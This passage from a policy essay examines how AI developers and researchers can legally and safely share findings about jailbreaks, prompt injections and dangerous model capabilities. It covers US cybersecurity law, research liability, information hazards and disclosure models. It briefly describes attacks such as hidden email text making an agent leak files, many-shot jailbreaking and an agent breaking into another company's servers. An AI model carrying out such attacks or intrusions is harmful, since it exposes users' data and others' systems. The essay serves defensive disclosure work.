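Congress could go further, as it did for hospitals. A 2005 law protects reports that hospitals make to patient safety organisations from most use in lawsuits, but leaves the original medical records available to injured patients. A similar law for AI would protect failure reports while leaving the underlying logs available to people who were harmed. Such a law would be much narrower than SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm caused by frontier AI. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI testified for that bill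 in April 2026 but backed away after public criticism.

### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers more protection than the agencies' guidance. It lets companies exchange "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with each other or the government for cybersecurity purposes. Indicators describe a threat or a security vulnerability, and defensive measures detect or block one. The Act protects companies that follow its rules from lawsuits over the sharing and from antitrust liability. It does not require recipients to act on a warning, although they could still face a negligence claim under other law.

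Congress wrote the definitions to cover attacks on computers and the information they hold, so some AI failures fit them better than others. Courts have not settled which failures qualify, but the wording suggests the following answers.

| Finding | Does the Act cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an email makes an agent send out private files | Very likely | The method defeats a control that protects information |
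| An agent breaks into another company's servers | Probably | The definition of a threat doesn't require a human attacker |
| A jailbreak gets a model to write code for cyberattacks | Arguably | The code threatens computers, but the jailbreak doesn't threaten the model's own system |
| A jailbreak gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen | Probably not | The danger is to people, not to a computer system |
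| A chatbot encourages a user's delusions | No | Nobody's computer security is at risk |

The Act also excludes conduct that only violates a consumer's terms of service. Tricking a chatbot into swearing probably falls under this exclusion. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the Act already covers AI developers sharing relevant research, but recommends that Congress add explicit language about AI.

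Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, and it lapsed at the end of September 2025. Lawmakers revived it that November, but it lapsed again briefly at the end of January 2026. They then extended it to 30 September. A law approved on 2 September moved the expiry date to 11 December, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The Act was still in force in early December.

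The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Thirty-five business groups asked Congress for the ten-year extension, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant committee, wants any long renewal to include limits on CISA, the cybersecurity agency, which he accuses of threatening free speech. His objection has little to do with how companies exchange threat information.

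Information that companies share before the Act expires stays protected afterwards. Any sharing after that date would have to rely on other laws. Companies can prepare for a lapse by writing exchange agreements that don't depend on the Act, but short extensions make it hard to plan an exchange that should last for years.

### Protected meetings with the government

Companies also lost a protected forum for talking to officials when the Department of Homeland Security dismantled the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) in March 2025. The Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI) replaced it in mid-2026.

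*CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes four kinds of council, including one for industries that don't fit the traditional sectors. That kind might suit AI developers. But the new charter leaves out the liability protections that companies valued most in CIPAC, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Without them, an executive could still describe general risks at an ANCHOR-CI meeting, but would have less reason to be candid about the company's own failures.

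On 12 November, the White House's AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to EconoTimes. The discussion produced no new legal protections.

### The legal risks for outside researchers

Outside researchers have most of the same legal worries as companies, usually without a legal department. The first is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the ban on exceeding authorized access, ruling that people don't violate it merely by misusing information they are allowed to access. A researcher who jailbreaks a chatbot through an ordinary account is therefore probably at low risk of prosecution. Using an AI agent to get into someone else's files carries much more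 legal risk.

Since 2022, the Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. This policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent companies from suing. It also may not cover a study of flattery or bias, since those aren't security problems in the usual sense.

Copyright law adds another risk because it forbids people to bypass technical locks on protected works, including software, with an exception for some security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a separate exception for research into the trustworthiness of generative AI. It found that researchers' difficulties came mainly from AI companies' control over their platforms rather than from the copyright rule.

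Terms of service are the more immediate problem. Longpre and Appel point out that these terms can prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which could include ordinary testing if read broadly. Trying to get harmful answers also violates most usage policies. A company is more likely to close a researcher's account than to sue, but without an account the researcher can't confirm the flaw or test the fix.

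Longpre and Appel summarise a proposal that includes standard wording for a developer's promise not to sue. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for many companies, published a similar text for AI research. Such promises need to cover jailbreaks explicitly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that existing protections may not clearly apply to jailbreaks, because many companies exclude them from their security programmes. The promises should also protect researchers' accounts.

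One developer's promise of safe harbour doesn't bind other developers, so a researcher who wants to test a jailbreak on ten companies' models may need permission from all ten. This discourages the testing that would show which companies to warn. A common safe harbour that every member of an exchange accepted would solve most of the problem. Confidentiality terms in bug bounties would still need a separate exception that lets researchers tell other affected companies.

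### Users' conversations and business secrets

A transcript of a real conversation may contain a user's name, medical history or employer's code. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act limits when some online services may disclose the contents of messages. The act has exceptions for consent and for protecting the service's own rights or property, but how it applies to chatbots isn't settled. The Federal Trade Commission can also take action against a company that breaks its own privacy promises.

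European data protection law requires a lawful reason for sharing personal data and limits the sharing to what is necessary. Protecting a computer network can be such a reason. Removing a person's name does not always make the data anonymous, because a detailed description of their job and illness may still identify them.

The 2015 Act overrides other laws when companies share information that meets its definitions, although it can't override European law. Those definitions are narrow, which matters for privacy as well as antitrust. A company has strong legal protection when it shares details of an attack on an email agent, but little or none when it shares a conversation about making a pathogen. Before sharing information under the Act, a company must remove personal details that it knows are unrelated to the threat.

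Trade secrets are easier to handle when they belong to the developer sharing the failure. The developer can leave its hidden instructions to the model and the exact thresholds of its classifiers out of the report. If it must share any of these, a confidentiality agreement helps preserve their legal protection. But a developer can't waive a customer's rights, so it shouldn't send a bank's code to another developer just because the code appeared next to a jailbreak.

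### May company A send company B fifty jailbreak transcripts?

Suppose two American developers want to exchange findings on 7 December 2026. Company A has fifty transcripts of a jailbreak that gets its model to help break into computer networks. The transcripts came from four sources.

| Source | Transcripts | What A should do |
|---|---|---|
| A's own testers | 20 | Remove company secrets and send them |
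| Consumers | 18 | Extract the attack method and remove personal details |
| Business customers | 7 | Check the contracts, and otherwise recreate the attack |
| A bounty researcher | 5 | Check that the bounty terms let A pass on reports |

Antitrust law is the smallest of the legal barriers, because a developer reporting a failure can send the method, the model version and the success rate while leaving out prices, customers and release plans. A written agreement should limit the recipient to using the material for safety and security.

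The 2015 Act arguably covers the exchange, because the jailbreak helps people attack computers, but A shouldn't rely on that argument alone to share the 25 customer conversations. A's testers can reproduce the jailbreak with invented requests, which would give B working examples that contain no private messages. If each took ten minutes, 25 examples would take a little over four hours.

Both companies should keep a record of what they did. A's message will show that A knew about the flaw, so A needs evidence that it was also fixing the flaw. B will need to show that it tested its own model after receiving the warning.

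Recreated conversations leave out the attackers' account details and network addresses, which a company may need to recognise criminals who move to its chatbot from another company's. These details can be personal data, and testers can't invent a useful substitute. The 2015 Act is most valuable here because it allows companies to share personal information directly related to the threat. If Congress lets the Act expire, a company could still share a recreated jailbreak on 12 December, but its lawyers would have to review a list of attackers much more carefully.

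## When passing on a finding does harm

A warning that breaks no law can still help attackers. The fifth premise in the case for sharing is that passing findings on doesn't help attackers more than defenders, which is in doubt for jailbreaks and discoveries about biological weapons.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. The paper lists such harms without weighing them against the information's benefits, so calling a finding an information hazard doesn't settle whether to share it.

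### Weaknesses, capabilities and clues

Some findings, such as a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, reveal a weakness. Such a prompt is what Bostrom calls a data hazard, specific information that an attacker can use directly. It is much less dangerous once the developer has blocked it.

Other findings reveal a dangerous capability. If testers learn that a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the developer may have no defect to fix, because the same knowledge makes the model useful to chemists. The developer can restrict access or add safeguards, but the model still has the ability.

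The mere existence of a finding can also be a clue. Bostrom points out that showing something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, can help others build it. He also describes an "attention hazard", where drawing attention to even a well-known idea makes it more dangerous, because attackers otherwise have to search through many ways of doing harm. When the US government forced Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026, would-be attackers could learn from the news that its safeguards were worth trying to break.

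Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the idea is valuable.

### When openness helps security

Computer security specialists like to say that there is no security through obscurity, while a wartime slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, reconciled the two by asking how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. His four cases could apply to AI failures like this:

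| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain: a jailbreak that has been on popular forums for a year | Open source: a test environment with an accidental internet connection |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military: a downloadable model's ability to help make a pathogen | Information sharing: a new universal jailbreak that developers can block |

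The universal jailbreak is the difficult case, because the sender has to tell defenders about it without telling attackers. Swire concluded that secrecy works best where defenders can identify each other and someone can order them to act, as in an army. Openness works better where many unknown people use a system and nobody can inform only the friendly ones. Frontier developers are closer to the army, since there are few of them and each controls the models it hosts, while the many companies that build on downloaded models are closer to ordinary software users.

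Secrecy also protects best against a first attack. If attackers can easily probe a defence many times, as they can with a firewall, they will learn what the defender is hiding. Anyone can try hundreds of prompts on a chatbot for the price of a subscription, so keeping a common jailbreak secret may not gain much time. But someone following a model's flawed instructions for growing a pathogen could spend months without learning which step was wrong. A list of the model's mistakes would be very useful to that person, so it is worth keeping secret for longer.

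It is hard to know how fast attackers learn. According to the security blog Shostack + Friends (2004), Swire underestimated this difficulty. A defender who guesses too low will make bad decisions, such as relying on a secret that attackers have already worked out.

### Why AI findings may favour attackers

When OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 language model in 2019, both sides of the argument borrowed ideas from software security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University published their own copy of the model to show that an attacker could easily do the same, and one of them pointed out that software embargoes often last only about a month.

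Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned against borrowing these rules. They argue that publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who can use a finding but couldn't have discovered it themselves. It makes little difference to attackers who would have discovered the information anyway, or to those who can't understand it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons and design explosives. A ready-made prompt would be more useful to such a group than to a government's hacking unit, which could probably write its own.

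It matters to defenders whether a fix exists and how easily it can be distributed. Software flaws are usually easy to fix, because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks and install it automatically. Flaws in physical systems are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system.

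Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are hard to change. For example, criminals have used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This works because people recognise each other by voice, and no company can patch that. Software that detects AI-generated material helps, but attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than for software vulnerabilities.

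Shevlane and Dafoe's argument is mainly about research that people could use to attack others, and it applies only partly to failures in AI models. A jailbreak of a hosted chatbot is more like a bug in a website, since one company can change the system for every user at once. By their criteria, sharing that jailbreak with the company's competitors could easily favour defenders. Their warning applies much better to findings about dangerous capabilities.

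They also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, because if every researcher reasons that way, everything gets published. They recommend that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

### The case against keeping quiet

Attackers may already have the finding. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examines more than 2,600 software vulnerabilities and estimates that 12.7% had been discovered more than once. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android.

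AI tools seem to have made it more common for different people to find the same flaw. In April, the Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026) wrote in the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to get a fix accepted. In May, Bagnall (2026) estimated that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, were reported more than once. Some participants in the mailing-list discussion concluded that developers should treat any flaw found with a language model as already public.

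That goes too far. If a third of Samba's bugs have had several finders, the other two-thirds have apparently had only one so far, at least among people who report what they find. Bagnall also pointed out that language models make it easier to turn a patch into an attack, so everyone needs to install the patch at about the same time. That takes coordination even if the flaw can't stay secret for long.

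Nobody has measured comparable rates for jailbreaks, but they may be high. The research Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite found universal jailbreaks by combining simple techniques that were already public. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a game in which disclosure can be the best policy only if hackers can easily search for new flaws. AI makes searching easier, which strengthens the argument for openness.

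Secrecy also removes pressure to fix the flaw. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a vendor that chooses when to release a patch and an authority that chooses when to publish the flaw. In the model, the vendor usually takes longer than is best for society, so the authority should shorten the embargo to speed up the patch. A longer embargo doesn't always produce a better patch.

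An early paper, *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, found no good data showing that embarrassment led vendors to produce more secure software. But *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) later estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. An earlier version of the study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), estimated that immediate disclosure led vendors to release the patch almost 29 days sooner.

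Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes a study of 473 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. When someone released attack code before a patch existed, criminals got a head start and companies didn't treat the problem as more urgent. A public notice can still put pressure on a vendor without including attack code, so a researcher who wants a faster fix should publish the existence of the flaw and withhold the working prompt.

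The other objection to secrecy is that people who aren't told about a flaw can't defend themselves against it, and can't easily tell why a company is keeping quiet. Swire's follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, separates the motive of protecting a system from that of beating competitors, and a company that hides a jailbreak may have both.

### How many people to tell

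If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking a finding before it stops being dangerous, the chance of at least one leak among n recipients is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 6% for six recipients and 40% for fifty.

Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how many people the recipients can protect and whether attackers would have found the flaw anyway. Suppose fifty developers have the same flaw. The six largest serve 80% of all users, and the other 44 share the rest equally. Attackers have a 20% chance of finding the flaw independently, which is between the overall rate that Herr and colleagues measured and Bagnall's estimate for Samba. However attackers learn of the flaw, they can then harm every user who is still unprotected.

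A developer that hears about an easily fixed flaw protects 90% of its users within a day. If nobody can fix the flaw, the developer can protect only 10%, perhaps by switching off a feature for some customers. The expected share of users harmed is then:

| Who hears of the flaw | Chance that attackers get it | Users harmed if a fix takes a day | Users harmed if there is no fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20% | 20% | 20% |
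| The six largest developers | 25% | 7% | 23% |
| All fifty | 52% | 5% | 46% |

In the example, telling everyone is best when a flaw has a quick fix, even though the finding is then more likely than not to reach attackers. Telling everyone more than doubles the expected harm when there is no quick fix. The danger of sharing the fixable flaw is lower than in the example, because a secret that only has to last a day is less likely to leak than one that must be kept longer.

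Telling more developers about a flaw, but not all of them, can do more harm than telling only the six largest. If the six largest and half of the others hear about the fixable flaw, the expected harm is 7.5%, compared with 6.9% if only the six hear about it and 5.2% if all fifty do. Each new recipient makes a leak more likely, and the developers who haven't been told bear most of that risk.

More generally, let r be the chance that attackers discover the flaw independently, λ the chance of a leak and s the share of users whom the recipients can protect. Sharing reduces the expected harm if

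s > λ(1 − r) / (r + λ(1 − r)).

If r, the chance that attackers will soon find the flaw on their own, is 20%, sharing it with six recipients is justified only if they protect at least 19% of users. With fifty recipients, they must protect at least 61%. If r is 90%, fifty recipients need to protect only about 4%. So it can be right to share even a flaw that is nearly impossible to fix, provided attackers are very likely to find it soon.

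These numbers are based on the assumption that all leaks are equally harmful and all recipients equally likely to leak. But a sender can choose recipients with good security, and most people who leak a finding won't leak it to a terrorist. The sender can also limit what could leak by choosing which details to share.

### Sharing in stages

A warning without the method is often enough, as it would have been for the open connection in Irregular's test environments.

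The sender of a test for dangerous knowledge can withhold the answer key. In a biology test, for example, the key might be the part that would help someone make a weapon. The recipient can run the questions on its model and send the replies back for grading. This is slower than letting the recipient grade them, but the key stays with the sender.

A sender can also mark how widely a message may be shared. Many ISACs do this with the colour labels of the Traffic Light Protocol. Red is the strictest label and clear is the most open. Amber allows sharing with people who need to know in the recipients' organisations and among their clients, and green allows sharing with their wider professional community. The labels depend on trust and don't stop a dishonest recipient from sharing more widely. Transluce reserves the right to give no advance notice to developers that have retaliated against researchers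 or that lack a reasonable disclosure policy protecting researchers from legal action.

Delayed publication gives trusted recipients a head start. In April 2024 Anthropic published "many-shot jailbreaking", an attack that fills a long prompt with invented conversations in which an assistant answers harmful questions, a pattern the model tends to continue. Anthropic had already shared the details in confidence with academic researchers and competing companies. It explained that the attack was simple enough for others to discover soon, and that the models of the time did not yet pose catastrophic risks. In one test, screening and changing prompts before they reached the model cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. The example above would support the same decision, because others were likely to rediscover the failure and recipients could act on the information.

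Limiting a finding to trusted recipients is difficult if nobody has prepared a channel for them, as happened in biology. In December 2011 a US advisory board recommended that two research teams leave important details out of papers on making H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. Officials tried to get the full versions to people with a legitimate need for them, but no workable system was ready. In March 2012 the board supported publishing revised papers in full.

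American policy has since required many federally funded scientists who study dangerous pathogens to plan how they will communicate risky results. The White House issued a broader policy in May 2024, and a year later President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. These rules were written mainly for federally funded laboratory research, so they give little guidance to an AI company that tests its own model's knowledge of viruses. California's SB 53 lets developers protect public safety by redacting the safety documents they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as public safety allows.

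For AI test results in biology, the most specific guidance comes from the industry. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), the Forum proposed three tiers of information in March 2025, which it called preliminary: what can be public, what should go only to trusted expert networks, and what companies should keep private. Its *Progress Update* of February 2026 gives information hazards as the reason for not publishing some of its safety tools. Such decisions would be easier to trust if someone outside the companies checked a sample of what they kept private, since outsiders may not be able to tell whether a result was withheld because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

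Anthropic and OpenAI faced a similar choice over flaws in cryptography rather than in AI models. In July 2026, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) detailed new attacks on a proposed signature scheme and a weakened version of a common cipher, neither of which affected systems in use. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Unlike Anthropic in July, they are withholding their methods, along with the exact dates of discovery.

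This division is sensible because organisations can move to newer cryptographic standards without knowing how the attacks on the old ones work. But it also had drawbacks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. The announcement also gives other researchers a clue, because they now know that AI can find such weaknesses.

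### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight models are the hardest case, since their developers can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Attackers can use a published flaw for as long as anyone runs the old version, but if nobody publishes it, deployers won't know about it. Nobody has a complete list of deployers, so a warning that reaches all of them will also reach attackers. What to publish depends mostly on whom the flaw endangers.

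Publishing a jailbreak for an open-weight model would do little extra harm through that model, because people who run it on their own computers can often remove its refusals by retraining it. But the jailbreak may also work on hosted models, whose safeguards users can't remove, so the finder should warn the makers of those models before publishing it.

Deployers need to hear about an attack that others can use against them. If hidden text in an email can hijack agents built on a certain model, the companies running those agents can filter their email, limit what the agents may do or switch models. They need to know the affected versions, the kind of input and the remedy, but they don't need the exact text used in the attack.

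In the model by Arora, Telang and Xu, workarounds are a reason to publish sooner, but they can also increase the total harm, because users who can apply them make things worse for those who can't. A small firm without an engineer may be unable to apply a workaround, so the warning should come with a filter or setting that the firm can use immediately. Releasing a corrected model also carries some risk, because attackers can compare it with the old version to find out what changed, as they do with software patches.

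A dangerous capability calls for more secrecy. Suppose testers discover that a popular downloadable model reliably helps users make a pathogen. Deployers can do almost nothing about copies on other people's computers, and attackers would learn from a public announcement which model to download. The testers should tell the developer, so that its next model doesn't have the same ability. They should also tell the government officials responsible for biological defence, who can strengthen defences that don't depend on the model, such as the checks that companies make before they sell synthetic DNA.

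Even a small group can't keep such a secret indefinitely. If five recipients each have a 1% chance of leaking it in any year, the chance of a leak within ten years is about 40%, the same as for fifty recipients in the earlier example. Secrecy helps only if officials use the time it gives them to improve those checks.
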